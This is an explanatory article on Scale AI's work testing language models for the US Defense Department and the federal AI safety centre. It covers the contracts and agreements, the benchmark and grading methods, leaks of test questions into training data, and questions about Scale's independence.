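# Scale AI's work as an evaluator of AI models for the US government

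## The company, the agencies and the agreements between them

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that supplies training data, AI software and model testing to AI developers and governments. Since 2024 it has had two public roles testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Scale a one-year contract to build a way of testing these models for military use. In February 2025 Scale announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, to develop tests jointly and run them for model developers. In both roles Scale is a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests a model but is neither its developer nor the government body that uses the results.

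### Scale and its research lab

Scale grew as a supplier to the AI laboratories. It organises people to label, write and grade the examples that models learn from. According to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), the company has more recently begun building AI applications for businesses and governments, including the Defense Department, and expects this work to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale AI (2026) reported more than $1 billion in new business across the two in a review of its 2025 results, and said the data business was profitable.

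In the same year, Meta, which develops its own models, invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Drew's *Inside Scale AI's New Robot Labs* put Meta's stake at nearly half the company, and the Wikipedia article *Scale AI* gives it as 49%, without voting rights. Jason Droege then ran Scale until Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over in July 2026. Scale therefore compares models while selling data to the firms that make them, and a competitor of those firms owns almost half of it. Scale AI's *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector* (2024) also named both OpenAI and the CDAO as users of the same commercial testing platform, Scale Evaluation.

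Scale began the research side of this testing in November 2023, when it opened its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). Its first head was Summer Yue, previously a safety research lead for Google's chatbot Bard, as McKay reported in *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*. (McKay uses "Analysis" in the lab's name, but Scale's own pages use "Alignment".) Scale wanted the lab to work with government to make safety testing more transparent and uniform across the industry. It planned to cover risks including those in President Biden's executive order on AI, such as dangerous content and cybersecurity weaknesses. McKay lists four lines of research: safety benchmarks, more reproducible test methods, automated rating systems that draw on Scale's data, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

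SEAL became known mainly for its public rankings of models. Scale launched these in May 2024 with the post *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), in which Craig Martell, who had headed the CDAO until shortly before, endorsed Scale as the kind of independent tester that government agencies need. Martell was endorsing a contractor that his own office had hired three months earlier. In 2025, by Scale's count, SEAL introduced 15 benchmarks and published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models.

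Since March 2026 Scale has used another name, Scale Labs. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) presented it as an expansion of Scale's research mandate and a new hub "extending SEAL's work". Liu did not announce that SEAL had closed, but referred to "previous benchmarks developed under SEAL" and assigned evaluation, SEAL's old field, to the new hub, so it is reasonable to treat Scale Labs as SEAL's successor. Safety testing is now one of several activities within a wider remit, which includes training models further after their initial training, agents that use tools over long tasks, the behaviour of AI systems inside companies, and work with governments and national research institutes. Recent papers on the Scale Labs site, which run to September 2026, include one on deploying agents in businesses and one on medical reasoning from health records.

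### The Pentagon's problem

The CDAO is the Defense Department's central office for data and AI. It absorbed the Joint AI Center, which had signed a purchasing agreement with Scale in 2022. In August 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the CDAO set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI and guide its use in national security. Generative AI systems, which include language models, produce text, images or other output on request. Demarest (2024) described the department as increasingly interested in the technology but still debating how to use it. An assistant could find files, answer routine questions or look up contact details, but the same tools could also aid disinformation campaigns, spoofing and cyberattacks.

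Language models are also hard to test. The military checks systems before they reach the field, a process it calls "test and evaluation", and this works best when someone can write down the requirement in advance. For example, a radar must detect an object of a given size at a given distance. A language model that summarises a field report has no single correct output. Its wording may vary each time, and it may include false statements worded as confidently as the true ones. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a good answer, and who is competent to judge one, before they can measure anything. The CDAO brought in Scale to work on that problem, and Demarest reported that Scale would produce benchmarks for it.

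### A safety institute with three names

The Biden administration announced AISI in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. AISI relied on companies to voluntarily share details of their models and follow the administration's testing guidelines, as it was not a regulator. Early on, Scale belonged to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST formed to support AISI.

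The first renaming came on 3 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out six tasks for the centre:

- develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
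- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security;
- assess American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- coordinate evaluation methods with other agencies, such as the Defense Department;
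- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Both views have some support. None of the six tasks contains the word "safety", and the last is trade diplomacy. But outside testers such as Scale still had a role, because the second task covers agreements with evaluators as well as developers. That task also directs the centre to "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. The centre also stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed that month.

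The second renaming followed from a wider change in the government's vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it the same day. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) explained that the order left the legal definition of the technology unchanged and exempted existing contracts. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last modified on 30 September 2026. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the testing body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

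The mission hardly changed this time. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The centre's circumstances have changed much more than its mandate. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the post within days in April, the next resigned after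 a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and from August members of Congress were asking why. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. A centre this small would clearly benefit from a partner that can write and run tests at its own expense.

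### What it takes to test a language model

The basic tool for testing a model is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest kind, each question has a reference answer that its writers consider correct, and the tester counts how many of the model's replies match. This works well for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but not for summaries, plans or advice, because two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common. For these, testers use human graders, who score each reply against written criteria or choose the better of two. The result then depends on the graders' competence, so in 2024 Scale interviewed its experts and checked their grading with "golden tasks", whose correct answers it already knew, before relying on their grades.

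A benchmark measures a model's ability only if the questions are new to it. Developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the web, which can include published tests even if no one intends it. The model may then reproduce an answer from that text, and the score no longer shows whether it could have worked the answer out.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose a model can truly solve a share *a* of the questions, and a random share *c* of them has leaked into its training data, so that it recalls those answers perfectly. Its expected score is

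*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

With a true ability of 50% and a leak of 30%, the model scores 65%. A better model with a true ability of 60% and no leak scores 60%, so it ranks lower. A reader who sees only the two scores cannot detect the error. Overfitting is a milder form of the problem, in which developers adjust a model to the style and content of a familiar test until it does better there than on similar work. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests.

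Testers usually rely on held-out data, questions they keep private so that no model can have trained on them. Secrecy is hard to maintain because testers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, where the developer can log every question. For its 2024 rankings, Scale AI therefore let a model enter by default only the first time its developer encountered the questions. Scale allowed exceptions for major launches, but greyed out those entries and noted the risk of overfitting.

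Outsiders cannot inspect held-out questions for errors or check whether the reference answers are right, so they have to trust the organisation that wrote them. Scale acknowledged this when it said it planned to have trusted third parties review its work. It therefore matters more who the tester is and who pays for the testing when a benchmark is private than when it is public.

### Who pays, and who owes what

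Three legal forms recur in Scale's dealings with the government, and money runs differently in each.

Under a procurement contract, an agency pays a contractor for specified goods or services. The 2022 agreement with Scale was looser. The Joint AI Center issued it as a blanket purchasing agreement, which sets terms for later orders, to give federal agencies access to Scale's technologies. Demarest put its value at nearly $250 million, but the stated value of such an agreement is normally a ceiling on orders and doesn't measure what Scale received.

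A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) makes a federal laboratory and a non-federal party research partners. Congress authorised these agreements in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code (official text on GovInfo), which does not allow the laboratory to pay its partner. Under the statute's definition, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the government may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The partner may contribute all of these as well as funds.

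Scale's 2025 agreement with AISI is a CRADA, as FedScoop reported, so NIST cannot have paid Scale for its work under it. Any return to Scale must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge, reputation or paying customers. Fenkell said Scale had the expertise and capacity to build evaluations, while the government knew the risks and could bring people together. The ban on payment covers only the CRADA. Other parts of the government can still buy from Scale, and the Pentagon has done so throughout.

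The third form is the production "other transaction" agreement (OTA). The Pentagon again pays, and the company must deliver a developed product, usually one that has come through a prototype project. The parties negotiate terms outside most of the usual procurement rules, which makes the form quicker and more flexible. In July 2023, Wang had urged Congress to commit further to "fast procurement methods".

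The Pentagon's awards to Scale AI have since grown. Scale AI reported two major awards in 2025, together worth nearly $200 million, from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The company then announced a $500 million Pentagon partnership in a headline on its blog. Most of this money is for AI software and data rather than testing models.

| Date | Government side | Event |
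|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Joint AI Center | Purchasing agreement of nearly $250 million for access to Scale's technologies |
| February 2024 | CDAO | One-year contract to build a way of testing language models |
| February 2025 | AISI | CRADA to develop and run tests of AI models |
| September 2025 | Pentagon | Production OTA for Scale's AI products |
| May 2026 | Pentagon | Expansion of the partnership to $500 million |
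| October 2026 | CAISSI | Release of DualChem, a chemistry test and the first benchmark from the CRADA |

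## Building a test of language models for the Pentagon

Scale announced its one-year contract with the CDAO on 20 February 2024, the day the office was due to open a conference in Washington. The announcement gave no price, as Demarest noted, and neither side has published one since.

In its press release, Scale AI promised to write benchmarks suited to the department's own uses, build them into its testing platform, and support the CDAO's wider strategy for testing language models. The CDAO would get a framework for deciding which models were ready to deploy for military work. Scale named only one use, organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what happened in an operation or exercise and what should change. It also promised real-time feedback for troops, and measures of how well a model handled military terms and knowledge.

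General benchmarks were a poor basis for such decisions. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) explains that benchmarks typically leave out the context in which people will use a model, because uniform tests make models easier to compare. It advises buyers to add tests of the specific use. Few such tests existed for defence. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that about 2% of the language model benchmarking studies posted as preprints concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity.

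The military already knew how to test simpler kinds of AI. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path* (2024) gave the example of a program that sorts pictures into dogs, cats and neither. The tester trains it on millions of pictures, holds back a varied subset, and counts its mistakes on that subset. Each picture already has a correct label that anyone can check. A language model's answers have no such label, so testers have to create a standard of correctness, and much of Scale's announced procedure was meant to create one.

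### From choosing topics to warnings in the field

The first step was to choose topics. DefenseScoop listed world knowledge, truthfulness and other subjects relevant to the department. Testers risk choosing topics that are easy to ask about. A test full of ranks and acronyms may be a poor measure of a model that staff will use to condense supply reports. Scale planned to collect users' opinions alongside the scores, which would help the CDAO notice this mistake if users complained about a model that had tested well.

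Next, Defense Department insiders would write prompts and good responses to them. Insiders know the vocabulary, but they also bring the habits of their own service and job. If most of the writers were Army intelligence analysts, a model might lose marks for answering as a naval logistics officer would. Testers could detect this by breaking the scores down by author. Large gaps between authors on the same topic would suggest that the test was measuring how closely a model matched the author's style. Insiders may also write tidier prompts than a tired officer would, so testers need to compare the test prompts with real ones.

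Several layers of reviewers would then assess the pairs until each response was as good as one would expect from someone in the military. That standard relies heavily on judgement, so reviewers can apply it differently without noticing.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two officers independently grade the same 100 summaries of after-action reports as pass or fail. Each passes 70, and they agree on 84. But two officers who passed 70% at random would also agree fairly often. Both would pass a given summary with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two graders, takes the agreement they reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached:

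κ = (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.26 / 0.42 ≈ 0.62.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These officers clearly share a standard, but their kappa is more than a third short of perfect. With the same raw figure of 84, kappa would have been only 0.11 if each officer had passed 90 summaries, because chance agreement would have been 0.82.

It follows from these numbers that both officers pass 62 of the 100 summaries and both fail 22. Of the other 16, each officer passes 8 that the other fails. Both therefore have a 70% pass rate, so comparing only their totals would not reveal the disagreement. A model that had written these summaries would score 62% if both officers had to approve each one and 78% if one approval were enough.

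The procedure therefore needs adjudication, in which someone settles the 16 disputed cases and records the reasons. If most of the disputes concern one question, such as whether a summary may omit a radio failure, the grading instructions need a new rule, and the officers can then grade a new batch to see whether kappa rises. More layers of review may not help if junior reviewers can see a senior officer's grade and defer to it, because agreement then rises without any improvement in judgement. Kappa also doesn't detect errors that both officers make, which could affect any of the 84 cases on which they agreed.

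Once the pairs had passed review, Scale would withhold them from model developers. The questions can still leak, or lose their value through use. For example, the product page for Scale's commercial testing service offers custom test sets that enable "precise improvements via new training data". This is useful to developers, but it invites overfitting to the test. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. A model that does much better on the old set than on the new one has probably overfitted to the old set.

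The experts would then run existing models on the held-out set. The results depend partly on the wording of the prompt and on settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest giving a model the same document several times and checking that it extracts the same information each time. Scores are also less precise when the set is small. If a model passes 70 of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a five-point lead over another model could easily be luck.

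Scale would use these results to write model cards, short documents that describe where a model works best and how it performed. A single average score can hide a serious weakness that separate scores for each task would expose. For example, a model could score 90% overall and still invent casualty figures in most of the reports that contain them. Cards also go out of date when a developer updates a model, so officials need to check that the card describes the version in use.

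Officials wanted to automate as much of this as possible, so that they would have a basic picture of each new model when it arrived. Automated grading of open-ended answers usually relies on another model, which may favour long or confident answers, or miss the same errors as the model it grades. Regularly comparing a sample of its grades with human grades would reveal this. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a paper by Scale's researchers, combines human and AI grading and tries to identify where AI can take over. Fast testing of new models may have remained out of reach. In a later proposal for national security testing, Scale AI argued that the United States should be able to evaluate a new Chinese model within days, and said "that capability doesn't exist".

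In the last and most ambitious step, models in use would alert CDAO officials when they began to stray from the domains in which Scale had tested them. This is hard because a new kind of request can look familiar. A model tested on summarising after-action reports might receive one with an instruction to plan the next operation, and almost all the words would match the tested material. Testers would find requests that the system had missed only by checking a sample of those that had raised no warning.

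A detector can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests a day and 1% fall outside the tested domains. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the warnings would be correct, and officials might soon stop reading them.

Even if every step worked, the procedure would measure the quality of a model's answers, not how much the model helps a unit do its work. A model could write acceptable summaries and still save no time if officers had to check every line against the original. CSIS recommends studies of uplift, in which people do the same task with and without AI.

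### Scale's published method and the question of SEAL

In the announcement, Scale AI cited its *Test and Evaluation Vision*, a testing methodology that it had published in August 2023 and described as the industry's first comprehensive one. Scale had released it alongside a new commercial testing product, and said at the launch that OpenAI was already using the product for red teaming.

The document divides a language model's quality into five parts:

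- instruction following, or how well the model understands what the user wants;
- creativity, judged within the limits of the request;
- responsibility, meaning that the model keeps to its design constraints, for example on bias and toxic language;
- reasoning, or whether its analysis is logically sound;
- factuality, or whether its statements are true.

Scale proposed testing language models through three continuing activities. In model evaluation, testers would compare each new version with the last, explore its strengths and weaknesses at major stages of development, and run a standard set of certification tests before release. In monitoring, software would review the answers of a model in service and pass suspicious ones to a human expert, who could add them to future tests. Red teaming would combine human attackers with automated methods.

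Scale expected different users to need different pass marks. Developers had found that training a model to be more helpful can make it less safe, and that training it to be safer can make it less helpful. Scale argued that the right balance for a children's homework assistant may be wrong for a model used in military planning. It also named leaks of classified information as a specifically military concern.

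Much of the CDAO procedure follows this plan. The model cards resemble the "report cards" that Scale proposed for major versions, and the warnings from fielded models are a form of monitoring. Neither Scale's press release nor DefenseScoop's account mentions red teaming, although Scale had argued in 2023 that evaluation and monitoring were not enough without it. The military contract added questions and answers from people who know the work, which a general method could not supply.

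The 2023 document is thin as a technical method. Scale described what testers should do but didn't specify sample sizes, a minimum level of agreement between graders, or pass marks. It presented no experiment comparing its approach with another. Scale also advised that government agencies would often need to hire an outside expert organisation to keep up, and offered its own services.

SEAL did not create this methodology, which Scale published three months before opening the lab. Scale did not name SEAL in its announcement of the CDAO contract, so the evidence that the lab's research contributed to the work is indirect. The best evidence involves the testing platform. Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023) assigned the lab to build evaluation products on that platform, including tools to help human graders, and three months later Scale promised to build the CDAO's benchmarks into it. The announcement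 also directed readers to Scale's product page. In a version of that page from May 2024 or later, Scale wrote that SEAL's research "will enable model-assisted approaches" to red teaming.

SEAL's public rankings and the CDAO procedure both relied on private questions and qualified graders, but so do many other tests. It is plausible that the CDAO used tools that SEAL had helped develop, but no public evidence shows that the lab's researchers wrote or reviewed the military questions.

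### What became of the test

No results from the contract are public, and neither Scale nor the CDAO has released a model card or a sample question. Held-out questions have to stay secret, and Scale intended the work to support models on classified networks, so the lack of published results doesn't show that Scale failed to deliver. But the CDAO could have published the number of questions, the agreement between graders or the range of scores without revealing the questions.

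The CDAO's own publications from the contract year contain little about Scale's work. Slides from its 2024 symposium, *AI for Decision Advantage*, list a talk by Scale on its "LLM system approach" in a working session on the maturity of language models. Ten months into the contract, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) still listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's current problems. The task force recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects and adopting new testing methods as they appeared, but did not mention Scale.

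In the same month, the CDAO released a public toolkit for people who run generative AI projects. According to its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit added 33 tools to an earlier one for responsible AI, along with a guide to help users decide whether generative AI suited their task. The CDAO did not credit Scale with any part of it. The toolkit guides projects from design to use rather than ranking models on military questions.

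Later outside assessments suggest that no shared military benchmark followed. CSIS, writing after the department was renamed in September 2025, found that the CDAO had published testing guidelines but had no active collection of benchmarks for military work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* described Scale's project as a promising pilot, but said that the department still lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. The memo called for the Pentagon to lead the testing itself instead of leaving it to vendors, and proposed adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. Both organisations worked from public information, so they could have missed a classified test set. Their findings are stronger evidence that the wider defence community had no common benchmark than that the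 CDAO received nothing.

In November 2024, while the testing contract was still running, Scale introduced its own military language model, Defense Llama. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some users in the combatant commands, which direct US forces in the field, already had access. Scale was now selling the kind of product that its benchmarks were designed to evaluate. Neither Scale nor the Pentagon has said whether Defense Llama was tested on those benchmarks.

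### Larger agreements, mostly for products

On 17 September 2025, Scale announced its next major agreement, a five-year production OTA with the CDAO for Scale's products, with a ceiling of $100 million. Harris (2025), writing for Scale in *From Prototype to Production*, said the agreement followed two and a half years of prototype agreements with the office. The testing contract falls within that period, but Harris did not say whether it was one of the prototype agreements.

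Defense Department organisations could use the OTA to buy three main products, on networks up to top secret. Scale Data Engine prepares data for training models, the Scale GenAI Platform lets staff adapt and run generative models on their own information, and Donovan helps analysts and commanders search and interpret large collections of documents. Testing was included as a function of the GenAI Platform. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* reported that the first project was a $40.7 million commitment for AI-ready data. That was about two-fifths of the original ceiling.

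In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its deal with Scale to $500 million. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg Government that the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). The terms let any part of the department start a project without a new competition, at prices already agreed, with the CDAO paying part of the cost (Harris, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, 2026). Army, Navy and Marine Corps organisations were among the customers.

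Harris said the projects so far covered computer vision, generative AI for decision support, and data operations. The platforms again included functions for testing models, and customers could order short engineering projects, but there was no separate line for independent evaluation. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* likewise described the deal as access to Scale's product line. Scale has not published a breakdown of spending, so the exact share that goes to testing is unknown.

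| Agreement | Stated value | Main purpose | Part that concerns testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 purchasing agreement | $249 million ceiling | AI testing services and tools | All of it |
| February 2024 contract | Not published | Military benchmarks and a testing framework | All of it |
| September 2025 production OTA | $100 million ceiling | Data, AI platforms and decision software | A platform function, with no separate sum |
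| First project under the OTA | $40.7 million | AI-ready data | None stated |
| May 2026 expansion of the OTA | $500 million ceiling | The same products, plus engineering projects | A platform function, with no separate sum |

The oldest agreement in the table, a purchasing agreement from 2022, was written for testing. Scale AI's *Contracts* describes it as a way for any federal agency to order AI test services, one order at a time. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists it as one of several awards under the same programme. Its record, last modified in April 2025, shows $0 committed to Scale under the agreement, the least of any agreement in the table, although the Pentagon has extended the period for placing orders to January 2027.

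## Testing models under the AI Safety Institute agreement

Scale announced its agreement with AISI on 10 February 2025, as the Pentagon's one-year testing contract was running out. This time the models would come from commercial developers, who could choose whether to take part. Scale said that AISI and SEAL would design the tests together, and that Scale would run them on models from developers of any size. Each developer would then decide whether to share the results with AISI and its foreign counterparts.

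Sharing abroad could save developers a lot of work, because ten governments or groups of governments had safety institutes or similar bodies, and each might otherwise want its own test. Christina Knight, who had worked at AISI on joint testing with the other nine before moving to Scale, made this point in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. But she added that no universal safety benchmark existed yet. The institutes' network finished its first guidance on good testing practice only in July 2026, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

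The developer's right to withhold results is a problem because AISI planned to use the test data to inform standards and policy. Suppose a developer tests five equally capable versions of a model, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of four points. The best of five independent scores will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations, or nearly five points, above the true level. If the developer shares only that score, AISI will overrate the model. Scale could have prevented this by requiring developers to register every test in advance and disclose all the results, but it announced no such rule.

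### The direct route

AISI already had a way to test models itself. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said that AISI would have access to each company's major new models before and after release. The parties would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and AISI planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. The two institutes released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November.

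Under these agreements government testers test the model themselves, so they see bad results as well as good ones. Knight said AISI's early work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to develop more AI. Scale instead named maths, reasoning and coding as its test subjects, which mostly measure general ability. Scale's channel would have been most useful to smaller developers that had no agreement with AISI, and could have given AISI a wider view of the industry.

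The centre, by then called CAISI, expanded its direct testing in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allowed testing that an outside company could not do through a model's ordinary public interface. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, to let testers measure what a model could do even if the public version would refuse. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

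### "Authorized" or "partnering"

Accounts of the February 2025 agreement differ on how much authority it gave Scale. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* called Scale the institute's first outside evaluator "authorized to assess AI models on its behalf", which suggests that a test by Scale would count as a test by the government. Scale's page describes the two organisations as "partnering to develop improved methods". On that wording, they were doing research together, and any tests Scale ran for developers would be Scale's own. FedScoop was working from a release that Scale had shared in advance, so the stronger phrase could have come from either FedScoop or Scale.

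The agreement's legal form, a CRADA, fits the weaker phrase better, and AISI could not have given Scale the power to approve models because it had no such power itself. FedScoop also wrote that AISI had "selected" Scale, but there is no sign of a competition. Fenkell later told FedScoop that the idea came from Scale's contacts with AISI when the institute was first set up.

Scale wrote that the tests "may include" maths, reasoning and coding, but it did not commit to any of these subjects. The first published test, DualChem, was about chemistry.

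NIST could have settled the question of authority, but it does not appear to have published a statement about the agreement. It usually announces such agreements, including those with developers. In March 2026 it published *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), about the same kind of agreement with a small non-profit. In early December 2026, NIST's list of recent AI news still included the OpenMined announcement but nothing about Scale or DualChem. Almost everything public about the terms therefore comes from Scale, directly or through reporters.

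No developer is publicly known to have used the channel. Scale promised more details "in the coming weeks", but neither Scale nor any developer seems to have announced a test since. A few months later, Knight described Scale's work with the American and British institutes as "preliminary research". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular as examples of the company's outside testers and mentions its work with CAISI, but does not mention Scale. Developers could keep tests private, so some may have used the channel without announcing it. Still, a service meant to attract companies of every size would normally have at least one customer willing to be named after almost two years.

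### Scale's proposal for a larger role

In May 2026 Scale gave a new account of the partnership and proposed the same arrangement for national security testing. According to Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale Labs builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government provides subject expertise and interprets the results. Scale does more of the work in this account than in its 2025 announcement, where it said the agreement would enable the government to create benchmarks, with independent organisations doing the testing.

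Scale was responding to the release of two models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Their developers had decided who got early access, a choice Scale argued private companies should not make. It also argued that the government relied too heavily on developers to test their own models and disclose the risks. It proposed that agencies choose the risks to study and commission tests before a crisis. Developers would provide early access under formal agreements. Third-party evaluators, "the backbone" of the system, would write the tests, run them and deliver the findings to the government.

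This proposal corrects two weaknesses in the 2025 channel. Findings would go to the government, apparently without the developer deciding whether to share them. Scale also argued that general benchmarks can show that a model is powerful, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. That criticism applies to maths, reasoning and coding, the subjects Scale had named in 2025.

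Other parts are less convincing. Scale wrote that Washington had no "standing, independent evaluation capability" two weeks after NIST reported CAISI's 40 evaluations. CAISI was already doing much of what Scale described, though one can reasonably argue that it is too small or depends too much on developers' goodwill. Scale also has a commercial interest in a system where agencies commission tests from companies like itself. It did not say who would pay, how the government would choose evaluators, or what would happen when an evaluator had business ties to a developer.

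When Scale announced the AISI agreement, it hoped to set up similar third-party testing programmes with other countries' institutes. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which Scale AI (2025) said would cover joint research, new benchmarks, red teaming and safety standards. Scale would also help inform how Korea put its AI Basic Act into practice, so a company that tests models would be advising on the rules for them. Scale did not mention a service through which Korean developers could volunteer models for testing.

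### Is Scale independent?

Scale presents itself as an independent evaluator, but it is independent only in the narrow sense of being a third party. Independence also requires that the evaluator gain nothing from a particular result, and Scale falls short of this because of its customers, its largest shareholder and its government sales.

Scale sells training data to the companies whose models it tests. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (June 2025) described it as best known for labelling data for all the major developers, including Google and OpenAI. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reported that both companies then said they would look for other suppliers. The business has shrunk but continues. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reported job cuts in December 2026 in the team that serves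 AI laboratories, which still include OpenAI and Google. That same week, in *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), deSouza spoke of deepening Scale's work with the leading laboratories.

These sales could bias a result in either direction. A lenient test might please a customer, but a harsh one might lead the customer to buy more data to fix the weakness. If the same experts write training examples for a customer and questions for a test, the customer's model may also learn from material very similar to the test, even if nobody leaks a question or intends to help the model.

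Meta's 49% stake is the more serious problem. Nusca (2025) wrote in *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang* that the June 2025 deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Wang and a small group of colleagues went to Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale would remain independent but that the deal would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta.

Because the shares carry no votes, Meta cannot use them to choose Scale's directors. But Wang stayed on the board, and Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a short news item from December, describes him as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. If that is right, the person in charge of AI at Meta also chairs the board of a company that tests Meta's competitors. Meta also has a financial interest in Scale's success.

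Meta's competitors may worry about confidentiality even more than bias. To use Scale's channel before a release, they would have to show an unfinished model to a company that Meta half owns, when they could take it directly to the government instead. No developer has publicly given this as a reason for not using the channel. Meta invested only four months after Scale announced it, so the channel had little time to become established first.

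Scale's sales to the Pentagon matter less, because the Pentagon does not develop the models that Scale would test under the CRADA. The sales therefore give Scale no direct reason to favour one of those models. But Scale's military products run language models, and a finding that such models were unsafe could hurt its sales. Scale may also be reluctant to report something that embarrasses the administration, because it has large agreements with the Pentagon.

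There is no public evidence that Scale has changed a result for any of these reasons. One defense of Scale is that the government interprets the results. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" and the policy decisions. This does limit Scale's power, but Scale has already influenced a score by the time officials see it, through the choice of questions, the reference answers and the grading.

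Officials could check the grading fairly cheaply. Suppose Scale had wrongly marked 10% of a model's answers in the model's favour. If officials re-graded 30 answers chosen at random, the probability that they would find at least one of these errors is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

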